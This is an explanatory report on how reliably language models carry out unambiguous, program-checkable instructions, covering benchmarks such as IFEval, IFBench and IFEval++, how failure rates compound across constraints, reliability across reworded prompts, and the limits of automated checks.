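# How reliably language models carry out unambiguous instructions, and what improves it

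## What does it mean to follow an unambiguous instruction?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and generates text in reply. People use prompts to ask for things such as a summary, a translation or a piece of code, usually with limits on length, form or content. Researchers use "instruction following" to mean producing output that does what the prompt says, including those limits, and "constraint" to mean a single requirement that an output can meet or break. Much of the practical interest comes from software that passes a model's reply straight to another program. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2026) gives the example of sorting legal documents, where a label outside the fixed set can break the workflow even if the reasoning behind it was right.

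Suppose a shop owner gives a language model this prompt: "Write a product description for our travel mug, which is steel from lid to base. Use at most 100 words, no commas, and the word 'steel' exactly twice." The model replies: "This mug suits early trains and long drives. Its steel wall feels cool in the hand and its steel lid closes with a click. The steel base sits flat on any desk." The reply has 32 words and no commas, but "steel" appears three times.

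A few lines of code could check these constraints, which makes them verifiable. The idea comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, a test set built on 25 types of instruction that code can check. These types, listed in *M-IFEval* (2025), a multilingual extension, include word limits, keyword counts and comma bans. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally: a model F turns a prompt x into a response y = F(x), and an evaluator checks y against the set of constraints C = {c₁, …, cₘ} that the prompt states. The mug prompt has three constraints (m = 3), and its word limit consists of a relation ("at most") and a number (100).

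The reply meets two of the three constraints, so its score per instruction is 0.67. Its score per prompt is 0, because that measure multiplies the three results together and one of them is zero. The owner asked for all three, so they presumably care about the score per prompt.

An instruction is unambiguous if competent readers would interpret it the same way, and so agree on whether an output obeys it. Even here, that agreement is a matter of degree. Readers could disagree about whether "steel-grey" counts as a use of "steel", or whether a hyphenated compound is one word or two, so the checking program has to settle such cases with an arbitrary rule. The reply above contains no such cases, and nobody who reads it would count two.

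### Four reasons for a bad result

If the owner had instead asked for "a short description that mentions steel a couple of times" and received the same text, readers could reasonably disagree about whether three mentions is a failure. The fault would lie in the prompt, because it is ambiguous. Ambiguity can cause worse problems than a repeated word. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when models that act through software tools should hold back, includes five cases built on verbs with two practical meanings. "Finalize", for example, can mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the five cases. One model saved the document rather than sending it, which the researchers attributed to luck.

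Instructions can also conflict. If a prompt sets a maximum of 100 words and later a minimum of 150, no output can satisfy both. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflicting instruction as one that a model cannot satisfy together with the original, as with "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". *ConInstruct* (2025) is a benchmark of such prompts, made by adding constraints to 100 hand-written tasks and then inserting contradictory pairs among them. If a rule establishes which instruction takes priority, the model can comply by following that one, but models have handled such rules badly. In *IHEval* (2025), which tests them, models scored 85.9 on formatting rules in the reference setting and 17.7 in the hardest case, where the current turn contained a contrary instruction.

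A model may also lack the knowledge that an instruction requires. If the owner wants the description to state the exact alloy, and neither the prompt nor the model's training contains it, the model can only invent one or leave it out. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied clarity and knowledge separately. Five models missed 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones. When the experimenters deleted what a question referred to, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time.

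The remaining failures are failures of execution, in which the model breaks an instruction that was clear and possible to satisfy, even though it had all the facts it needed. The reply to the mug prompt is an example. The prompt clearly rules out a third "steel" and supplies the only fact required, and deleting one word from the last sentence of the reply would make it valid. The rest of this report covers failures of this kind.

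Telling them apart from the others takes some care. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), a classification of how applications built on language models go wrong, engineers often mistake the effects of an ambiguous prompt for bad reasoning. Lim and Lim offer a neat way to keep knowledge out of the picture. They gave 20 models the same multiple-choice questions, with the same answer options, and changed only the labels that the model had to reply with. Mean accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 63.06% with the labels 1 to 4 and 32.62% with the labels I to IV. A model's knowledge of chemistry does not depend on how someone numbers the answers, so most of that gap must come from how the models handled the labels. (These were older open models, which the experimenters had compressed to fit on one graphics card, so the size of the gap tells us little about current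 systems.)

### The bottleneck argument

This report focuses on execution, although much advice about language models concerns how to write better prompts, because execution limits what a clearer prompt can achieve. Let *s* be the chance that the prompt states what the user wants, and *e* the chance that the model executes a prompt that does. The chance of a good result is then *s* × *e*. If *e* is 0.8, even a perfect prompt gives a 0.8 chance of a good result, and rewording can't raise that chance further unless it also raises *e*.

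The same formula shows when the argument fails. A small increase in *s* improves the product in proportion to *e*, and vice versa, so an equal increase helps more when made to the smaller factor. A careful user with *s* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.8 gets a good result 76% of the time. A perfect prompt would raise that by 4 percentage points, while a perfect model would raise it by 19. For a hasty user with *s* = 0.4 and the same *e*, a perfect prompt would add 48 points and a perfect model only 8.

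*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the hasty user's situation. It uses 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. The evaluators judged every run against the complete specification, even when the model had received an ambiguous or incomplete one.

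| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

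With a complete prompt, the success rate was 76.5%, which leaves 23.5 points for everything that can go wrong on the model's side. An ambiguous goal lowered success by a further 51.5 points, so a user who writes such prompts has more to gain from clarifying the goal than from improving the model. Part of the drop comes from the set-up, since a model that asked for clarification got no reply and its run counted as unfinished. But Huang and colleagues estimated that replies would have raised success with a missing goal only from 12.5% to 36.6%. The researchers created these gaps on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in real prompts. The 76.5% is also an imperfect measurement of *e*, because each run had a limit of 300 seconds and some tasks may have been too hard for some models even when clearly described.

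The simple product also assumes that models never meet a requirement the prompt omits, but they often do. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of application and measured how often outputs met each one with and without a mention in the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unmentioned requirement more than 98% of the time. If *g* is the chance that the model supplies what the prompt left out, the formula becomes *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *g*. The total still cannot exceed *e* as long as *g* is no larger than *e*. A vague prompt lowers the total only slightly where *g* is high, as with common formatting habits, but severely where *g* is near zero, as with the unstated access rules in the last row of the table.

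The two factors are not independent, because adding requirements makes a prompt more complete but can lower *e*. In the same study, outputs met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o (2024) met them 85.0% of the time on average.

### How small failure rates compound

If a model meets each of 19 requirements 85% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it meets all 19 in under 5% of outputs. In general, a model that meets each of *n* constraints independently with probability *p* meets all of them with probability *p*^*n*. For ten constraints at 0.95 each, that is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

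| Chance of meeting each constraint | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 30 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Under the multiplication rule, a model must meet each of ten constraints about 97.8% of the time to produce a fully compliant output 80% of the time. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark that adds instructions to programming tasks, uses the same rule to explain why most advanced models of that year scored below 50 on tasks with three or more instructions.

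The rule assumes independence, which means that knowing the reply avoided commas doesn't change the probability that it got "steel" right. If failures cluster, so that an output that breaks one constraint tends to break several, more outputs meet every constraint than the rule predicts. Fewer do if satisfying one constraint makes another harder to satisfy. Probability theory limits how far off the rule can be. With ten constraints at 0.95 each, the chance of meeting all ten is between 0.50 and 0.95, whatever the dependence between them.

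The rule also needs the right *p*, which matters more. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the product with six models' actual results on writing tasks. Multiplying the success rates measured for each instruction on its own gave predictions for ten instructions that were off by 0.34 on average. With rates measured when all ten instructions were present, the error fell to 0.02. Low success rates at ten instructions might make the second method look somewhat more accurate than it is, since they leave little room for error, but the pattern was the same at five instructions, where the errors were 0.21 and 0.04. So multiplying seems roughly valid for simple format rules, but *p* can't be assumed to stay the same as instructions are added.

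### Where the probability comes from, and what can raise it

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to different outputs, which is why we speak of the chance that a model follows an instruction. This chance, *p*, is the share of outputs that comply. The procedure has no separate counter for words or for uses of "steel", so anything that prevents a third "steel" has to do so through the probabilities at the point where the model might generate it.

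Those probabilities come from training, and the first and largest stage is pre-training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in enormous quantities of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but has learned only to continue text. Given the mug prompt, a base model might well write the description. It might equally continue with a second brief for a different product, because documents with one such brief often contain more.

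Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to shape the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers have used it mainly for mathematics and code, but the reward can also come from a script that counts commas.

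After training, a model can still spend more computation on each answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines this approach, called test-time compute or test-time scaling, as using more resources while answering without changing the weights. In the sequential form, the model works longer on a single answer. It may generate intermediate text, known as thinking or a chain of thought, before the final reply, or it may criticise a draft and then revise it. For the mug, the model could write a version, list each "steel" in it and remove one before the owner sees anything.

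The parallel form generates several answers and keeps one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express its success rate as the chance that at least one candidate is right, multiplied by the chance that the selection then keeps a right one. If a model satisfies all three mug constraints 60% of the time and its drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of three drafts complies is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, and a short script can pick out a compliant one without error. At a success rate of 1%, even 50 drafts would contain a compliant one only about 40% of the time. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that gains level off because, after the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computation, so further gains have to come from more work on each individual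 answer.

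## How often do models obey a single instruction that a program can check?

Researchers measure this with a verifiable benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a small program to check each constraint. IFEval set the pattern in 2023 with 541 prompts, each containing one to three constraints from a list of 25 types. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* explains that the benchmark's designers added randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks, used a language model to discard illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The filtering was necessary because random constraints can conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words.

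To score a model, the tester sends it each prompt, saves the reply and runs the matching Python functions. The function for a comma ban searches for commas, and the one for a word limit counts words. Each returns pass or fail, so two laboratories that check the same replies get the same score without paying anyone to read them.

Literal checking can fail a reply because of text outside the requested content. Suppose the model corrects its third "steel" in the mug description but opens with the line "Sure, here it is:". The comma in that line breaks the comma ban, even though the description itself is fine. IFEval therefore has two scores. For the strict score, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it checks eight versions: the original, plus every combination of deleting the first line, deleting the last line and removing the asterisks that mark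 bold or italic text. The reply passes if any version does. The mug description then passes, but so can replies that break an instruction. For example, a 104-word reply passes a 100-word limit if its first line contains five words. The strict score is the relevant one if the shop's website publishes replies automatically, but an owner who copies the text out of a chat window might reasonably prefer the loose one.

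In the first tests, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1%. The loose scores were 2.4 and 3.9 points higher, respectively, so stray opening lines and bold text caused only a small share of the failures.

### What a nearly perfect score means

GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval in 2025. Small models had improved too, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some with only two billion weights, or parameters, scored above 80%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If GPT-5's score counts whole prompts, it failed about 22 of the 541. With so few failures, a handful of badly written checks could change the ranking of the top models.

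Saturation shows that strong models nearly always obey these 25 types of constraint, at least in IFEval's wording (the next section covers other wordings). A failure rate of 4.1% would still mean 41 bad descriptions in a catalogue of 1,000 products.

A high IFEval score doesn't show that a model would obey a type of constraint that IFEval leaves out. Developers know what the test contains and can prepare for it. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, an Nvidia model whose developers generated training data by combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraint types. A high score after such training could come from a general skill or from practice on those 25 types.

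### IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to tell these apart. It has 58 constraint types that are not in IFEval. Some came from language model users who had tried such constraints themselves, and the researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a Python function could check. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires every *N*th word to be in French, and a third requires each sentence to be a fixed number of words longer than the one before.

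The researchers attached most of these constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They chose requests left out of the public release so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. Human annotators then confirmed that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense for a summary. This produced 300 prompts with at most two constraints each.

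IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, one message contains the task and its constraints. In the multi-turn setting, the user first asks for the task alone, receives a reply, and then asks for a rewrite that obeys the constraints. Results conflict on whether the multi-turn setting is easier, as it might be if it lets the model concentrate on the constraints. Of two versions of a small Qwen model trained on single-turn prompts, the one that started from a post-trained model scored 45.9% in the single-turn setting and 71.7% in the multi-turn setting, while the one that started from the base model scored 55.8% and 50.0%.

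At release, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than these models and even those the researchers had trained specially for the purpose.

### Overfitting or harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues infer that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its particular constraints without learning to obey constraints in general. They reason that the two benchmarks share a task and a scoring method and differ only in their constraints. But the new constraints are not only unfamiliar. Many are also harder, because the researchers looked for challenging ones. For example, most people would struggle to write a paragraph using only words whose length is a prime number. So the gap between the two benchmarks can't establish overfitting by itself.

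The same researchers' training experiments are better evidence, because they hold the difficulty of the test constant. In one, copies of a model practised the same constraint templates with different numbers filled in. For "at most *N* sentences", one copy trained on the range that the test used, 1 to 20, and another trained on values between 20 and 40. Copies trained on a different range from the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval. In a second experiment, adding IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Models can evidently learn constraints one at a time, and even one range of numbers at a time. These runs used a model with eight billion parameters, though, so they show that overfitting can happen, but not that it explains GPT-4.1's score.

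The scores for individual categories support the same conclusion. Before any of this extra training, the eight-billion-parameter model, a version of Tülu 3, scored 94.2% on IFEval's format constraints and 35.2% on IFBench's. Some of IFBench's constraints are harder, such as nesting brackets five levels deep. Others, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence or each word on a new line, don't look much harder than writing everything in capitals, which is in IFEval. A cleaner test would compare nearly identical instructions. For example, both benchmarks include an instruction to answer with one of several listed options, and IFBench's version only adds a ban on explanations. If a model obeyed IFEval's version but not IFBench's, difficulty would probably not be the reason.

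Both explanations are probably right, and nobody has measured how much of the gap belongs to each.

### Where models stand in 2026

The best models now do far better on IFBench than the leading models of 2025 did. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, Grok 4.3 at its medium setting is first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, runs 294 prompts five times each and reports the average success rate. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is therefore about one prompt, so the top three are effectively tied. Stanford AIMS Lab, which also uses 294 items, counts a prompt as passed only when the reply satisfies all its constraints.

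In May 2026, Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, published a wider selection of Artificial Analysis's results. It presented them alongside the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one measure of general ability.

| Model | Intelligence Index | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | between 54.3% and 58.6% |

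Claude Opus 4.7 has the same score for general ability as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, but it scores 15 to 23 points lower on IFBench. If the new constraints were simply harder, general ability should predict the results better. Scores cluster by developer. The leading Claude models all fall in the same narrow band, and two Grok models had the highest scores at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that precise instruction following overlaps little with what most laboratories train for, and rarely improves as a by-product of work on coding or tool use. If he is right, a model's score is good evidence of whether its developer worked on this skill.

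The rise since 2025 is harder to interpret because IFBench's constraints and checking code are public, so a developer could prepare for them as others did for IFEval. Low scores may also occur because some models favour the task over an odd constraint that would spoil the answer, which the checking program records as a failure. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models differ in this, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tending to favour the constraint.

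Sources disagree about whether IFBench has itself become saturated. Ai2 wrote in a May post that it had not. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index "due to saturation", because it no longer distinguished the best models well enough. The May scores don't seem to fit that description, though newer models may have closed the gap by then. The removal also doesn't mean that models have mastered the constraints, since the leader still fails about one prompt in six.

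### Which constraints fail most

Models rarely fail to meet an ordinary requirement when it appears alone, and most failures involve particular kinds of constraint. The Tülu model's results before the extra training give an idea of how much performance varies.

| Kind of constraint | Benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Format (titles, bullet points, JSON) | IFEval | 94.2% |
| Upper and lower case | IFEval | 82.9% |
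| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3% |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6% |
| Counting | IFBench | 45.3% |
| Format (nesting, indents, templates) | IFBench | 35.2% |
| Sentence-level rules | IFBench | 13.3% |
| Word-level rules | IFBench | 7.0% |

Many of the word-level rules apply to every word in the reply. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another forbids neighbouring words from sharing a first letter. The model can break such a rule at any word, so the multiplication from the previous section applies even within a single constraint. A model that picks an allowed word 95% of the time would produce a compliant 50-word reply only about 8% of the time.

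Models fail counting constraints less often than people commonly think, probably because several of these constraints only set a minimum. A long reply will contain "at least *N* pronouns" whether or not the model counts them. The mug prompt's "exactly twice" also sets a maximum.

These figures come from one small model and rather artificial rules. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 21 constraints closer to office work. They asked for marketing emails, product reviews, internal memos and FAQ entries, and recorded how often the responses met each constraint. The table shows six constraints that a program checked.

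| Constraint | Lowest of seven models | Highest | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in JSON | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid the given keywords | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use two or three paragraphs | 57% | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 62% | 91% | 64% | 82% |
| Hit a readability score of 70–80 | 42% | 81% | 54% | 60% |
| Put the body into lists with dashes | 7% | 99% | 42% | 66% |

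The readability score is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word, and every model had some trouble controlling it. Performance on formatting rules is less predictable. Models made almost no errors with JSON, a standard notation for structured data, but Llama 3.3 70B obeyed the rule about dashes 99% of the time, while an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 obeyed it 7% of the time. Format constraints are therefore not easy in general, although IFEval's figures might suggest they are.

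The rates also understate how well these models would follow one constraint alone. Each prompt contained between 1 and 20 constraints, and some are hard to satisfy together, such as using dashed lists and writing two or three paragraphs. Some of the failures on lists must come from such conflicts.

Lim and Lim's experiments avoid this competition because their only format rule is to answer with one of four labels, yet the models differ just as widely. OLMo-2 32B scored between 71% and 72% whether the labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim also deleted the text of the answer options, so the models could only guess a label. They averaged 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. If valid guesses were right 25% of the time, as random guessing would be, only a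 little over half of the replies were valid labels. Adding three worked examples to the ordinary prompts did not significantly improve the results. These models are older, so their failure rates are probably out of date. The variation between models is a better guide to current systems, since IFBench scores also vary between developers.

### What the checks get wrong

A program can misjudge a reply even when the constraint sounds objective. Code can count commas exactly, but it needs a pronunciation dictionary or a rule of thumb to count syllables, and one IFBench constraint requires words to alternate between odd and even syllable counts. Another requires the reply to start with a verb, but some words, such as "book", can be a verb or a noun. A few prompts also require factual knowledge. One asks for all the European capitals above a latitude of 45 degrees, in order from north to south.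 A model that ordered the list carefully but had the wrong latitude for one city would presumably fail, even though its mistake was about geography and not about what the instruction required.

Errors like these may explain some of the remaining failures on IFBench. The top score has risen by less than half a point since May, as one would expect if some prompts were nearly impossible to pass. Confirming this would require reading the failed replies.

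Exact matching creates a different problem, because it can reject answers that a human reader would understand. Lim and Lim accept only the bare label, so "The answer is II" counts as wrong even when II is the right option. This standard is correct for a program that expects a single symbol.

Researchers often use a second language model to judge constraints that no program can check, such as keeping a consistent tone. Purpura and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and compared its verdicts with those of two human experts on 250 replies. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. On the instruction to avoid contradictions, the judge gave five of the seven models a perfect score. Perfect scores over hundreds of replies would be very unlikely if it wrongly failed even a few per cent of good ones. Its mistakes on that instruction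 must therefore be almost all bad replies that it passed, so the perfect scores may reflect the judge's leniency more than the models' performance.

The scoring is also lenient because Purpura and colleagues' checks return a value between 0 and 1, and any value of at least 0.5 counts as full compliance. Depending on how a check calculates partial credit, a reply could break a rule in several places and still pass. So the results for keeping every sentence to 25 words or fewer, above 99% for all seven models, deserve some caution.

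Even a flawless check detects only what it was written to detect. The reply "Steel steel" is short, has no commas and uses "steel" exactly twice, so it meets all three of the shop owner's constraints and would get full marks under IFEval's method. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that restricting a benchmark to verifiable constraints can make the constraints seem contrived, and Purpura and colleagues object that a rule about how many words appear in capitals has little to do with real applications. An advantage of such rules is that nobody can dispute whether a reply obeyed them. But a model's success rate on prime-length words is weak evidence about whether it will keep a product description under 100 words. The shop owner would learn more by running the mug prompt a few hundred times and counting the failures.

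## Does a model that obeys once obey every time?

Suppose the shop owner runs the mug prompt 300 times and 270 of the descriptions comply, a success rate of 90%. Whether that is good enough depends on how the owner uses the model. If the owner generates three descriptions and keeps the best, only one has to comply, but if a website requests a new description for every visitor, they all do. If several employees each write their own version of the prompt, the model has to obey every version.

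Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a prompt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Reliable@k, which Dong and colleagues introduced, is the share of test cases in which a model succeeds on all *k* closely related versions of a prompt, with one attempt at each. When *k* is 1, all three equal ordinary accuracy.

For larger *k* they can differ enormously. Say the model obeys the original mug prompt 90% of the time, a reworded version 80% of the time, and a version with a limit of 90 words 50% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the results for *k* = 3 are:

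| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@3, original prompt | 1 − 0.1³ | 0.999 |
| pass^3, original prompt | 0.9³ | 0.729 |
| reliable@3, all three versions | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.360 |

Reliable@3 is either 1 or 0 on a single test case, so 0.36 is the average the model would score over many products like the mug. A developer could truthfully report any of the three numbers, but only the first makes the model look as if it needs no more work.

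### Small changes to the prompt

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called IFEval++ to measure reliable@10. They used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 IFEval prompts, which gives 541 test cases of ten prompts each. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a harmless constraint, and three change a value in the original constraint. If the original constraint has no value to change, as with "reply in JSON", the last three change the task instead.

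One of the original prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. A reworded variant asks for a "blog-style article" with the same minimum, and another asks for around 450 words. A third adds that the post should be plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The checking program doesn't test for this formatting, so a model can fail that variant only by writing fewer than 400 words.

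In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. A change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts that it had passed. Any reply within 600 words also satisfies the looser limit, so the changed number must have led the model to generate a different and longer reply. Results were even less stable when the prompt asked for "around" a number of words.

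The main experiment covered 46 models. By default, the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the scores reflect differences between prompts rather than random sampling. The table shows how often four models passed the original prompt, the original plus the three variants of each kind in turn, and all ten prompts.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With harmless additions | With changed values or tasks | All ten |
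|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but it lost 18.3% of its original score. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, lost 61.8%. Rewording lowered scores the least for all four models. Adding harmless constraints lowered them more, even though the program never checked those constraints. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra constraint makes a reply harder to plan, even when it is compatible with the rest of the prompt.

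A model's rank can change when it must pass all ten prompts in a case instead of only the original IFEval prompt. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and seventh on all ten. Qwen3-8B scored 3.3 percentage points higher than Gemma on the original prompts but 2.8 points lower on all ten. Models of the same size can also differ. Llama 3.1 70B passed all ten prompts in 57.1% of cases, 13.9 points less than its successor with the same number of parameters.

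Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, checked the variants for errors such as contradictory constraints. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 faulty prompts that the researchers had created to test it, but accidental errors may be subtler than deliberate ones. Scoring ten prompts together also magnifies the effect of any faulty prompts that remain. If 1% of the prompts were impossible to pass, and they were scattered at random, about 10% of the test cases would contain at least one. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the cases, so at least that many are passable, but we don't know how many of the others are.

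### Failures cluster on certain prompts

If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten prompts in a test case about 66% of the time (0.959^10). It actually passed all ten in 78.4% of the 541 cases, so its failures must cluster in certain cases.

The only other explanation is that the variants are easier than the originals. Without any clustering, GPT-5 would need an average pass rate of about 97.8% on the variants to get its result, and nothing about their design suggests that they are easier. Clustering is unmistakable in weaker models. If its failures were independent, Qwen3-0.6B would pass all ten prompts in 0.4% of cases, but it did so in 22.2%.

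Clustering also appears when the prompt doesn't change. Dong and colleagues sampled ten replies to each IFEval prompt from each of four models and calculated pass^10. The second column of figures below shows the pass^10 expected from each model's ordinary accuracy if its replies were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts if independent | Ten attempts at the same prompt (pass^10) | Ten related prompts (reliable@10) |
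|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B obeyed 85.6% of the prompts all ten times, so all its failures came from the other 14.4%. If its average success rate was still about 92% with random sampling, it failed those prompts more than half the time. The 8% average error rate therefore came from a large risk of failure on a few prompts and close to none on the rest.

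Two models can have the same average success rate of 90% but fail in different ways. Model A might have a 90% chance of obeying any prompt each time it is given, while Model B always obeys nine prompts out of ten and never obeys the tenth.

| Model | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: failures spread evenly | almost 100% | 35% |
| B: failures on certain prompts | 90% | 90% |

In general, if *pᵢ* is the success rate on prompt *i*, pass^k is the average of *pᵢ*^*k* over all prompts, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*. For the same average success rate, differences between prompts raise pass^k and lower pass@k. Model B is much better for automation, because the owner can run each prompt a few times, find the ones that fail and rewrite them. But retrying doesn't help with a prompt that model B never obeys. Real models fall between the two models, and sampling several replies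 and keeping one that passes raised scores on IFEval++.

Passing the same prompt ten times in a row is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. All four models scored 12 to 18 points lower across ten related prompts than across ten attempts at one prompt. Some of that gap exists because some variants are harder. The rest comes from differences that someone who only repeated the original prompt would miss.

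### The same requirement in different words

IFEval++ changes several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied only the sentence that stated the length. Thirteen models answered each version three times, and a program counted the words in each reply.

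The table gives average compliance for 11 of the models. The researchers excluded two Gemini models because their recorded replies were extremely short whatever the wording, possibly due to a fault in how the software extracted them.

| Wording of the requirement | Replies with exactly *N* words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly *N* words | 49.5% |
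| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than *N* words | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N* | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except *N* | 18.7% |

Two of these wordings, "no length other than" and "no word count except", come from a second round of tests. The plain wording scored 49.2% in that round, almost the same as before, so random variation can't explain differences of 10 or 20 points. A failure can be as small as one extra word. Given the plain request for five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." With the "avoid using any number" wording, it added "here" to the end.

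The results don't support blaming negative phrasing for low compliance. The double negative "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain instruction, and a positive sentence can also do badly. In a comparison of nine models, compliance was 54.9% with the plain wording, 36.7% with the positive "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*", and 33.8% with the negative "avoid using any number". The sentences differ in length, word order and where the number appears, so Zhan and colleagues can't say how much each difference contributes.

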